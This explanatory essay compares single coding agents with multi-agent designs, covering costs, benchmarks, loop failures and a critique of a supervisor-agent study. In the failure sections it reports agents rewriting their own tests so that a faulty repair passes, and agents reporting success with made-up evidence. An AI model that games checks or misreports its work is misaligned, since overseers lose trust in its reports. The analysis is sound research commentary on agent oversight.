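# One coding agent or several: whether single agents get stuck, and what adding more agents gains and costs

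## How the two designs work and how they are compared

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to produce text, to write and change software. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and the agent reads the code, edits files and runs commands. Two widely used coding agents are Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. In their simplest use, both run as a single agent, meaning that one model works in one continuous conversation and chooses its own next action until it declares the task finished. A multi-agent system puts two or more instances of a model on the same task, each with its own conversation, and has them divide the work, review it or repeat it. Researchers and companies disagree about which design gives better software for the money.

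### One agent and one bug

Suppose a hotel uses a small Python booking program, and a clerk files a bug report because the program billed a guest for minus 28 nights after a stay from 30 January to 2 February.

The agent's software sends the model a prompt that contains general instructions, a list of tools (search, read a file, edit a file, run a command) and the bug report. The model cannot touch any files itself. It replies with text, and the text may include a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. The software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, places this cycle, the agent loop, at the heart of every AI agent. On the hotel bug it might go like this:

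1. The model searches the code for the word "nights" and finds that the billing code calls a function named `count_nights`.
2. It reads the function, which subtracts one day of the month from the other: 2 − 30 = −28.
3. It writes a short test with the guest's two dates and runs it. The test fails, which confirms the cause.
4. It edits the function to subtract the full arrival time from the full departure time and keep the whole days. The test now gives 3 and passes.
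5. It runs all the tests that the project already had, and one fails. A guest who arrived on 10 March at 15:00 and left on 12 March at 11:00 now pays for one night instead of two, because 44 hours contain only one whole day.
6. It edits the function again, so that it ignores the hours and compares calendar dates.
7. It runs all the tests, and they pass.
8. It replies with a short message and no tool call, and the loop ends.

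Only the model decides when the work is finished. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but neither cap is on by default, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*. Such a run can go wrong at step 5. If the model responded to the March failure by adding one night to every stay, it would break the January test, and removing that night would make the March test fail again. A run that continues like this without progress is stuck.

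The harness is the software around the model: its tools, prompts, limits and stopping rules. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, also includes safety checks and session saving. One of the harness's main jobs is to manage the context, the text that the model can see at a given moment. The context has a maximum length, measured in tokens, which are chunks of text often shorter than a word. By step 8 the context holds the search results, the function and the output of every test run, and a real task can fill it with hundreds of tool calls.

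When the conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces it with a summary so the agent can continue, a step called compaction. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and the most important pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A summary of the hotel run that left out the guest from March could lead the agent to undo its own repair. The full record of the model's thoughts, actions and tool outputs, called the trajectory, can be kept outside the context. Claude Code writes every message and tool result to a file, and researchers read records like these to find out where a run failed.

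### Several agents on the same bug

Claude Code and Codex both let a lead agent, which holds the whole task, start helpers called subagents. The lead might ask one subagent to find every place where the program calculates the length of a stay, another to search the code for refunds and a third to write tests, all at the same time. Each gets a message describing its job. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with an empty conversation, sees none of the lead's earlier steps and sends back only its final reply. This keeps the lead's context short, but the lead never learns what the subagent saw and left out of its reply. If the refund code counts hours and the reply omits that, the lead will fix the billing and leave the refunds wrong. Agents can also affect each other's work through shared files. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes all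 Codex subagents as working in the same folder as the lead, so one agent can change code that another relies on without telling it.

Other systems copy the division of labour in a software team. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions AgentScope, in which one agent reproduces the bug, the next repairs it and the last tests the repair. Each agent passes on what it produces, first a failing test, then a changed file, then a verdict. On the hotel bug, the testing agent would discover the March guest, but this helps only if the sequence can return to the repairing agent. Some designs give the roles more contact. MAGIS, which is included in the survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), has four agents that hold meetings. A pipeline resembles a team with fixed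 roles but is simpler, because it is a fixed sequence of model calls (locate, repair, validate). The model does not choose the next step, so a pipeline contains no agent in the sense used here.

One agent can also do the repair while another watches it. In a system built by Liu and colleagues, the working agent must send its plans and questions to a supervisor for advice at set points, for instance before it writes a fix. A supervisor shown the plan for step 4 might have asked what happens when a guest arrives in the afternoon. The supervisor also reads the worker's session history at intervals and steps in when it finds signs of stagnation. A reviewer, by contrast, gets only the finished change and returns comments, and the two agents can go back and forth until the reviewer has no more objections.

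Several agents can each attempt the whole bug on their own copy of the program, without communicating. Their finished changes go to a selector, which may be a set of tests, another call to a model, or both. DEIBase, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, has a language model score and rank the candidates. If one attempt spends an hour adding and removing a night while another compares calendar dates from the start, the selector only has to recognise the better one, though it might fail to do so without the March test. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, argues that one agent with a shared history can replace a writer and a critic, or a sequence of roles, but not parallel attempts, because their value lies in their independence.

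### How researchers score the results

Most of the older comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems from a larger set, SWE-bench, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the human repair, but not the tests that decide its grade. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's repair, while the rest already pass and must still pass. In the hotel example, a test of the January guest would be the first kind and a test of the March guest the second, and an agent that stopped after step 4 would fail the task. The score is the share of problems that the system solves completely.

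The benchmark has become less useful for comparing the two designs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of these had serious faults in the tests or the description. Every leading model OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original repairs or problem texts from memory. The best systems now solve nearly every problem in the set. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. A second agent can add almost nothing to these scores, so the benchmark can now compare the two designs mainly on weaker models.

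Newer studies ask agents to build whole programs, partly because short repairs give subagents little to do. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) gives this reason for its choice of tasks. NL2Repo has 104 tasks, each a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, has 200 tasks. In each, the agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original on any input and compare the results with its own version. Both benchmarks grade the work with tests hidden from the agent. Few runs on the hard tasks pass every test, so Lyu and colleagues score each run by the share of tests it passes, and a program that does not build gets zero. The agent has to judge when to stop, and it can stop when its own checks pass but many hidden tests still fail.

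Neither kind of score isolates the effect of the number of agents. The public ranking on the SWE-bench site mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts or add a reviewer, and these also differ in their models and harnesses (the software around the model). OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% of a smaller SWE-bench set, depending on the harness. A comparison of one agent with several therefore needs the same model on both sides and, as far as possible, the same tools. It also needs many tasks or repeated runs, because the same system can score differently on the same task from one run to the next (rerun variation).

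### What a run costs

Model providers charge by the token, and an agent resends the whole conversation with each call. If a conversation starts with *S* tokens and grows by *g* tokens per call, *N* calls send *NS* + *gN*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens in total, which grows with the square of the number of calls. For example, an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and task text and adds 2,000 per call (500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by tools) sends 2.36 million tokens over 40 calls, although the conversation never exceeds 100,000. At the ordinary prices for Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the run would cost $9.84.

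Caching lowers this cost. The provider stores its processing of a prompt and charges much less to reuse it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. An agent's prompts normally do, because the harness only adds text to the end. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $5 per million tokens for storing new text with Opus 5.5 and $0.20 for reusing it. OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price for cached input to GPT-6 Sol. With caching, the user pays the high price for each token of the conversation once and the low price on every later call, and the 40-call run costs $1.34.

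The table compares that run with a lead and three subagents, assuming all four start with 20,000 tokens, grow at the same rate and share no cached text.

| | Calls in total | New text stored | Cached text reused | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 40 calls | 40 | 98,000 | 2,262,000 | 20,000 | $1.34 |
| Four agents, 10 calls each | 40 | 152,000 | 1,008,000 | 20,000 | $1.36 |
| Four agents, 20 calls each | 80 | 232,000 | 2,888,000 | 40,000 | $2.54 |

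If four agents could split the work perfectly, they would cost almost the same as one. Storing each agent's opening instructions would add to the cost, but their short conversations would be cheap to resend. An imperfect split costs more because subagents read files that the lead has already read, each tests its own part, and the lead makes further calls to write instructions, read reports and fit the pieces together. This extra work, called the coordination cost, nearly doubles the price in the last row. Agents that work in parallel may still finish sooner, so a team can do better than a single agent given the same time but worse given the same budget.

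An equal-cost comparison estimates how well one agent would have done if it had spent as much as the team. In this example, the team's $2.54 would have paid for 66 calls by the single agent instead of 40, allowing much more checking. Alternatively, it would nearly have covered a second, independent attempt. To compare the designs, Lyu and colleagues save the agents' files every five minutes, or every ten in their longest runs, and score each copy. This gives them each design's score after any given number of minutes or dollars.

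### The dispute

Liu and colleagues studied 150 failed repairs and concluded that the single-agent design is "inherently vulnerable", because an agent can persist with a failing plan and has no other agent to correct it. Others reply that extra agents multiply the cost, lose information when they hand work to each other, and make conflicting decisions. A fair test has to compare several agents with one agent given the same budget.

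## How single agents got stuck in 150 failed bug repairs

Liu and colleagues called the single-agent design "inherently vulnerable" based on 150 failed repairs from three tools, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved 265 (53.0%). Tools + Claude, a plainer agent from Anthropic, solved 245 (49.0%). Agentless, a pipeline, solved 254 (50.8%). The two agents had the same model and similar tools, yet their scores differed by 20 problems, more than either differed from the pipeline's.

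These figures were published in September 2025, so they don't show how often current agents fail. But the paper's conclusion is about a design that is still used with much better models.

### How the annotators sorted the failures

Liu and colleagues took the tools' logs from the public SWE-bench repository rather than running the tools themselves. At least one of the three tools had failed on 329 of the 500 problems, and they drew 150 of these at random. A human developer would need less than 15 minutes for 38 of them, 15 minutes to an hour for 92, and longer for the other 20. Two doctoral students first read 50 OpenHands logs and drew up a list of failure types. Four annotators then went through the sample, with two reading each case independently. For every failure, they noted its type, cause and effect, and the step at which it emerged.

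Sorting of this kind depends on judgement, so the researchers measured how well the annotators agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.72 and 0.77 for the types of failure and for the decisive steps, which conventionally counts as substantial agreement. The annotators settled the remaining differences by discussion. They identified 342 failures in total, because one problem could involve several.

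The taxonomy divides 25 types of failure into three phases. In the location phase, a tool looks in the wrong place. On one problem, a tool searched for "verbose", a word from the bug report, and edited a file of option settings, but the bug was in three other files. In the repair phase, the tool finds the right place but writes a bad fix, for example by wrapping the failing line in code that ignores errors. The iteration and validation phase covers failures that occur while an agent tests its repair, reads the result and tries again. Agentless has no such phase, and 51.3% of its failed problems contained a location failure. Iteration and validation failures occurred in 49.1% of OpenHands's failed problems and 51.7% of those of Tools + Claude. For OpenHands, this phase accounted for 27% of failures on easy problems and 64% on hard ones, although the sample had only 20 hard problems.

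### Four ways of getting stuck

Four of the types describe an agent that keeps working but gets no closer to a repair.

In *non-progressive iteration*, the agent edits the same piece of code again and again. Each version differs from the last only in trivial ways, such as a renamed variable or a reordered condition, and the bug remains. The hotel agent that adds a night to every stay, removes it and adds it again would be an example. Liu and colleagues describe the pattern in general terms, but *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) gives a concrete case from an older model. An agent running GPT-4, given a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, edited the code in its first step and then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the run ended after 32 steps.

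*Blind strategy switching* is almost the reverse. After a failed attempt, the agent drops its approach and starts on something unrelated, so pieces of incompatible repairs pile up in the code. Even an agent that was right the first time can do this. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5 had worked out the correct repair for a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which was to sort a list of cluster centres. Its text-replacement command matched nothing and left the file unchanged, but reported no error. When the tests kept failing, the agent discarded the correct idea and switched to an inferior one.

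*Validation retreat* means changing the test instead of the program. On a problem in the web framework Django, an agent's repair failed a test script that the agent had written itself. The agent rewrote the script, arguing that the new version would "better match real Django usage", and left the faulty repair unchanged.

An agent has *context amnesia* when it loses track of the original goal, or of the current state of the code, in a long conversation. On another Django problem, an agent correctly identified a database error, but then ran into an unrelated setup error and pursued that instead. More often, according to Liu and colleagues, an agent forgets its own edits and tries to replace lines it has already changed.

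The term *cognitive deadlock* refers to an agent that persists with a failed strategy and cannot correct itself. Non-progressive iteration fits this definition well, but blind strategy switching does not, because that agent changes its strategy too readily. An instruction to try something different could get the GPT-4 agent out of its cycle of edits and errors, but it would encourage the GPT-5 agent to abandon a correct repair.

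### The argument for an inherent weakness

The study's case against the single agent has five steps:

1. Failed runs last much longer than successful ones.
2. They last longer because the agent is stuck.
3. The agent is stuck because its reasoning is flawed, and not because it lacks information.
4. A single agent has no way to correct its own strategy.
5. The single-agent design is therefore inherently vulnerable and needs oversight from outside.

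**The length of failed runs.** OpenHands finished 80% of its successful runs within 25 rounds of thought, action and result, but it took 54 rounds to finish 80% of its failed runs. Some of this difference would appear even if agents never got stuck, because a run ends when it succeeds. An agent that has a 6% chance of finding the repair in every round, and whose harness stops it after 50 rounds, would reach 80% of its successes by round 24, while every failure would last 50 rounds. This agent is never stuck, since its fiftieth round is as likely to succeed as its first, yet its successes and failures differ in length about as much as those of OpenHands. Real agents also submit wrong repairs early, which shortens some of their failures, so the example shows only that run length is limited evidence of getting stuck.

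Hard problems also lengthen runs, whatever the outcome. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 problems. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same problem, those that solved it took more steps on average (44.0) than those that failed (39.6). This comparison has its own bias, because stronger agents tend to read more code before their first edit and to test more, which takes steps. The cleanest test would compare successful and failed runs of one agent on one problem, but the data contain only one run for each agent on each problem.

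In the public OpenHands runs that Liu and colleagues studied, failures took 98.6 steps on average and successes 54.1, a ratio of 1.8 (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*). Liu and colleagues also write that failed problems took on average 3.5 times as many steps as successful ones, which cannot be true of OpenHands's failures in general. They give that figure in a sentence about failures in which flawed reasoning led to loops, so it probably applies only to that worst group.

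Many of the long runs were probably stuck. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agent designs, cites a separate study by Bouzenia and Pradel that found repetitive cycles of actions in the failed runs of three agents, including OpenHands. But the rise from 27% to 64% is not a count of stuck runs, because the iteration and validation phase also includes agents that could not start a project's tests or misread the output. Liu and colleagues call misread output the most common error of this phase in OpenHands's runs, and found that writing the repair remained the main bottleneck for all three tools.

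A later study gives a better idea of how runs fail. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs of seven models from 2025 in three harnesses, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. For each run, human annotators marked the decisive error and the point after which the agent never got back on course. The median failed run lasted 27 steps and the median decisive error came at step 7. The median gap between that error and the point of no return was a single step. Only 18% of the agents stopped soon after that point. The others went on in different ways:

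| What the agent mostly did after the point of no return | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped quickly | 18% | 4% |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% |
| Reported success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% |

Only 15% of the failed runs were loops in the plain sense, with the agent repeating one approach. Agents that repaired the wrong problem also persisted with a failed plan, and together the two groups account for 39% of failed runs and 68% of the wasted steps. Cognitive deadlock was therefore common and wasteful, but most failed runs in this study ended in other ways.

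An agent may also persist in a mistake without repeating anything. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without a message, and the agent wrote the entire site in the wrong folder. Each step was new and looked like progress, and no error message appeared until step 23. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) also places the decisive step early, at a median of 28% of the way through a run, across 47 runs.

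Liu and colleagues attributed about 65% of the failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment, such as a broken test setup. The 65% supports the claim that missing information is not the main problem, but it does not measure how often agents get stuck, because it also covers many other reasoning errors. Agentless, for example, has no loop to get stuck in, but it often failed by searching for a word from the bug report and editing the wrong file.

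Experiments suggest that both reasoning and memory contribute to agents getting stuck. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest kind of loop, in which an agent repeats an earlier tool call and gets exactly the same result. Its main test bed, CodeGym, turns small programming problems into tasks that an agent must solve through a series of tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made at least one such repeat in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness replaced older parts of the history with a summary.

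To find out why, the authors stopped runs at 300 points and asked the model for its next action, once with the record of its latest tool call and once without it. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of the samples with the record and 48.8% of those without. An agent that has lost the record of a failed attempt is much more likely to make the same attempt again, however well it reasons, and the harness determines which records it loses. Yet in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that it could still see word for word, and extra memory would not prevent that.

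The argument is weakest on the ability to self-correct. Zhao and colleagues examined 610 successful runs, and in 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Signs of trouble, such as error messages, were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But the agents responded to at least one of these signs in 92% of the successful runs, and did so before the point of no return in only 37% of the failed ones. Single agents can evidently correct themselves, but not reliably.

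An agent can get into a real loop and still solve the problem. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the GPT-4 run on the Astropy bug with another agent's run on the same bug, based on the model Kimi K2. That agent read the code first, then also fell into a cycle of edits and failed tests, but it got out and fixed the bug. Both runs took 32 steps.

### From "often" to "inherently"

Even if the rest of the argument held, Liu and colleagues' study could not show that getting stuck is inherent in working alone, because it compared two single agents with a pipeline and included no multi-agent system. (They later built a supervisor for OpenHands, but that was a separate experiment.) Chen and colleagues point out that MAST, a catalogue of the ways multi-agent systems fail, also lists repeated steps. A second agent running on the same model may even share the first one's blind spots. *Understanding Software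 Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Pujar and colleagues, 2025) analysed five repair systems, one of them made up of specialised subagents. When a bug report was vague, letting a system try several times to write a test that reproduced the bug helped little, because it often repeated the same failed attempt.

The evidence also comes from one model, which the study lists as a limitation. A weakness found in Claude 3.5 Sonnet could come from the model, the harness or the single-agent design, and separating these requires changing one while keeping the others fixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção were able to do this for the model and the harness. With SWE-agent as the fixed harness, the share of problems solved varied by 51.5 percentage points across six models. With the model fixed, changing the harness made a difference of 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 3.8 for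 Claude 4 Sonnet. Much of what looks like a weakness of the single-agent design in 2024 may therefore have come from the model.

Developers can also add a remedy to a design that lacks one by default. Chen and colleagues note that OpenHands itself has a detector that flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a harness that inserts a reminder into the conversation after five identical tool calls. The harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) also prompts the model to do something else when it rereads the same material without making an edit. These rules need no second agent, and they cost almost nothing to run because they make no extra model calls.

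Rules that look for fixed patterns can miss loops. If an agent renames a variable between two otherwise identical edits, it has made two different tool calls, so a rule that counts identical calls would miss what Liu and colleagues call non-progressive iteration. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) addresses this by adding a model as a judge. After a rule flags a possible loop, the judge reads a digest of the last 24 actions and decides whether the agent is stuck or still making progress. The judge sees neither the code nor the task, but adding it is already a step towards a second agent.

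Stopping an agent from repeating itself can also leave it no better at the task. When Chen and colleagues had the harness refuse repeated calls, Qwen3-8B still proposed one in 71.3% of tasks, and its success rate barely moved. They then trained the model on its own loops, using each repeated call as an example of what to avoid and the next action that broke the loop as an example of what to do. The share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For Qwen3-8B, looping seems to have been mostly a symptom of not finding the solution. Two larger versions of the model gained about seven points each from the same training, so some of their loops had kept them from solving tasks within their ability. In all these cases the remedy was a change to a single agent.

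The claim that oversight must come from outside assumes that an outsider can see the trouble in time. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the beginnings of 600 runs and judge whether each had already passed the point of no return. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but even when given the task's requirements, it caught only 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return. Such an observer could save money by ending hopeless runs, but it would rarely catch a mistake early enough to rescue the repair. A supervisor that the working agent consults before it acts might do better, since it would not have to detect the mistake from the log.

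### Newer models

Failed runs are still longer than successful ones in newer models, but the gap has narrowed. Mehtiyev and Assunção report the following figures for OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model in OpenHands | Problems solved | Extra length of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 30% |

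The first row, which contains the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, is an outlier. The OpenHands software also changed between these submissions, so the models may not account for all of the decline. SWE-agent's extra length fell similarly, from 60% with GPT-4 to 35% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Failed runs can still use far more tokens than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), five models attempted one software task in seven different harnesses. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median successful run used 81,510. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain the gap because there was only one task, but failures may have been concentrated in the harnesses that used more tokens.

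Chen and colleagues also found exact repeats in four Gemini models of the 3.1 to 3.6 generations, and runs with a repeat failed much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, failed in 48% of runs with a repeat and 12% of those without. A single repeated call was enough for them to count a run as looping. They also had the harness summarise the Gemini models' history after only 1,400 tokens, far earlier than a coding agent would in normal use. The results therefore show that newer models can loop when they lose their history, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

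Loops seem to have become a minor problem in ordinary bug repairs. Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three times each on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in a deliberately simple single-agent harness. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed. Every run ended with the model submitting a repair before it reached the limit of 250 steps or $5. The most common failures were faulty repair strategies and logic (90) and misunderstandings of the problem (71), and their list of failure types doesn't include loops. Their method may hide some loops, because they labeled each failed run only by its earliest decisive mistake, so a loop that began with a misunderstanding would count as a misunderstanding. They also mention "reasoning inertia" and waste in the failed runs.

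Starting again was sometimes enough to solve a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16 of the 100 problems in only one or two of its three attempts, and GPT-5 did the same with 14. Each agent used the same model and harness in every attempt and had no supervisor.

In a typical failed run, therefore, the agent chose to submit a wrong repair. It stopped too early rather than getting stuck, and stopping too early becomes a serious weakness when agents build whole programs. Bug repairs are also short tasks by current standards, and an agent that works for many hours has far more opportunity to get stuck.

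## Adding a second agent as supervisor

Liu and colleagues then built a system to provide the outside oversight they think a single agent lacks. Their Expert-Executor system adds a supervisor, the Expert, to OpenHands. The Expert acts as a senior technical lead, following the work and giving advice, while the Executor does the work that the single agent did before. Both agents run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

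A run goes like this:

1. The Executor reads the bug report and sends the Expert its understanding of the problem before it explores the code. (Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues place this step after the exploration.)
2. It looks for the cause, and before it writes a fix, it presents its proposed solution to the Expert.
3. It edits the code and runs tests. If it gets stuck, it has to ask for help.
4. Every 25 rounds, the Expert reads the history of the session. If it finds stagnation or a strategic error, it steps in without being asked.
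5. The run ends after 40 rounds at the latest.

The Expert's prompt contains the name and a detailed explanation of every failure type that the annotators had found in the 150 failed repairs.

With these settings, the Expert can make only one periodic review, at round 25, because the next would come at round 50. This review is the only chance of help for an agent that is stuck without noticing it. OpenHands's successful runs had mostly ended by round 25, so many good repairs would be complete before the review. The experiment therefore mainly tests the consultations in steps 1 and 2.

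### A worked example

Django can open a database's command-line program, which for PostgreSQL is psql. Some databases require an encrypted connection, so the developer's Django settings include a security mode and certificate files. Django did not pass these settings to psql, and the problem django-11239 is to fix this.

In the original run, OpenHands collected the right settings but passed them to psql as command-line arguments. This failed because psql reads them from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives from whatever started it. In the supervised run, the Executor again planned to use arguments, but it had to show the plan to the Expert before writing any code. The Expert replied that psql takes these settings from variables such as `PGSSLMODE`, which gave the Executor the right approach.

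The advice was useful, but the agent wasn't stuck; it had made one wrong assumption about psql. Liu and colleagues classify the original failure as insufficient domain knowledge. The Expert and the Executor both run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model could produce the correct fact when checking a plan, even though it hadn't used that fact when making the plan. A single agent might also have produced it if told to check its own plan, or on a second attempt.

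### The result and its baseline

Liu and colleagues ran the system on the 108 problems in their sample that OpenHands had failed, and it solved 24 (22.2%). Sixteen of the 24 were of medium difficulty and one was hard.

The Expert did best against three types of failure. In six of the solved problems, the original agent had misread the output of its own tests. In five, it had hidden the error instead of fixing its cause. In another five, it had made a mistake in the program's control flow, the order and conditions in which its steps run. Liu and colleagues also mention progress on iteration anomalies, the category that contains loops. But the three types they single out are errors of judgement that a reviewer can catch in a plan or a test log, not the deadlock that motivated the design.

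For comparison, they report that OpenHands with a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved only 7 of the 108 as a single agent. This figure is hard to reconcile with the public results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the same combination solved 352 of all 500 problems, so it failed on 148. The older version had failed on 235, so the newer one must have solved at least 87 of those (235 − 148), or 37%.

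The 108 problems are in effect a random sample of the 235, so Claude 4 Sonnet should have solved about 40 of them. Liu and colleagues don't give the settings for their baseline, but a limit of 40 rounds might have held the newer model back. Whatever the reason, the baseline result of 7 is a poor guide to what a better model can do alone.

### What a plain rerun would have solved

The paper doesn't report the more important baseline, a second run of plain OpenHands on the same model. All 108 problems were in the test because OpenHands had failed them once, and an agent that fails once may succeed on its next try without help. Liu and colleagues call the problems "previously intractable", but a single failed run can't establish that.

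Plain reruns would explain the result if OpenHands solved each of the 108 problems with probability 22.2% when it tried again, since it would then solve 24 on average. The Expert also uses tokens, and if it doubled the cost of a run, an equal-cost comparison would allow two reruns per problem. The success rate per rerun, *r*, would then only need to be 11.8%, which is the solution of 1 − (1 − *r*)² = 24/108.

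Rates of this size are realistic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two simple harnesses, ten times for each combination and setting, on all 500 problems. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text, even with the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words turned off. In one pair of runs on a Django problem, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later inserted its new method in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

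These early differences change many outcomes. Mistral's Devstral-2 model solved 63.5% of the problems in one attempt and 76.2% in at least one of five. The four extra attempts therefore solved 35% of the problems that the first had missed. For DeepSWE-preview, a smaller model, the figure was 28%.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code three times on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. Its counts imply that a typical run failed 78 tasks, that a second run solved 11 of these (14%), and that a third solved about 7 more. Reruns can also solve a much larger share of failed tasks. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times on 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, 16 passed in some runs and failed in others, and one failed every time.

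The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' comparison of two single agents on the same model, OpenHands and Tools + Claude, neither of which had a supervisor. The two agents solved 205 problems in common. Tools + Claude also solved 40 of the 235 problems that OpenHands failed, and OpenHands solved 60 of the 255 that Tools + Claude failed.

| Second attempt | Earlier failures solved |
|---|---|
| **With a supervisor** | |
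| Expert-Executor, on OpenHands's failures | 22% (24 of 108) |
| **Without a supervisor** | |
| Tools + Claude, on OpenHands's failures | 17% (40 of 235) |
| OpenHands, on Tools + Claude's failures | 24% (60 of 255) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one rerun | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two reruns | 23% |
| DeepSWE-preview, four reruns | 28% |
| Devstral-2, four reruns | 35% |

At a rate of 17%, a plain rerun would have solved about 18 of the 108 problems, with about a one in ten chance of solving 24 or more. At 14%, it would have solved about 15, with about a one in seventy chance of solving 24 or more. The Expert may well have helped, but probably with about six to nine problems rather than 24. A fifth of OpenHands's original failures had lasted more than 54 rounds, so the supervised agent worked under a tighter limit, which counts in the Expert's favour.

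Testing only on earlier failures also hides any harm. If plain OpenHands ran again on all 500 problems, solved 17% of the 235 it had failed, and again solved 265 in total, it would gain 40 problems and lose 40 others. A test on the 235 alone would show only the gain. Liu and colleagues don't report how the supervised system does on problems that OpenHands had already solved. A supervisor can lead an agent to abandon a correct plan, as GPT-5 did on its own with the scikit-learn bug.

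### What the Expert could add

Because both agents use the same model, the Expert adds no knowledge that the Executor lacks. It does add a separate conversation, different instructions, and a pause before each important step, but only the separate conversation needs a second agent. The Expert's periodic review works from the Executor's history and may inherit its assumptions, whereas the reviewers in Devin, Cognition's coding agent, start with an empty context.

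The instructions also gave the Expert an advantage it would not have in ordinary use. The annotators derived the failure types from 150 problems that included the 108 test problems, so the Expert received descriptions of mistakes that agents had made on the problems it was about to supervise. Most of the types are general, so the leak may be small, but Liu and colleagues use django-11239 itself to illustrate insufficient domain knowledge. The other 127 problems that OpenHands failed would have made a cleaner test, because the annotators had not read most of them.

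An experiment could separate these effects by running three versions on all 500 problems with the same budget: plain OpenHands run twice, a single agent with the list of failure types in its prompt, and the full system. If the single agent with the list did as well as the full system, the list would be the useful part. Liu and colleagues ran only the full system, only on the failed problems, and did not report its cost. Their result therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a single agent needs outside oversight. It does show that agents often fail problems they are able to solve, and adding a supervisor is only one way to get them to solve more of those problems.

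### Independent attempts and a selector

The most direct alternative to a supervisor is to run several independent attempts and have a selector choose among them. A run that gets stuck does little damage because it only produces one bad candidate, and nobody has to detect that it was stuck. In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the potential gain on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench.

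Agentless, Aider and Moatless, each run ten times with unchanged settings, all solved more than 1.5 times as many problems across the ten runs as in an average run. Different systems overlapped even less. Aider and Moatless, for example, solved 79 and 80 problems, with only 53 in common. Ten systems with similar scores solved 26.6% of problems on average and 54.3% between them.

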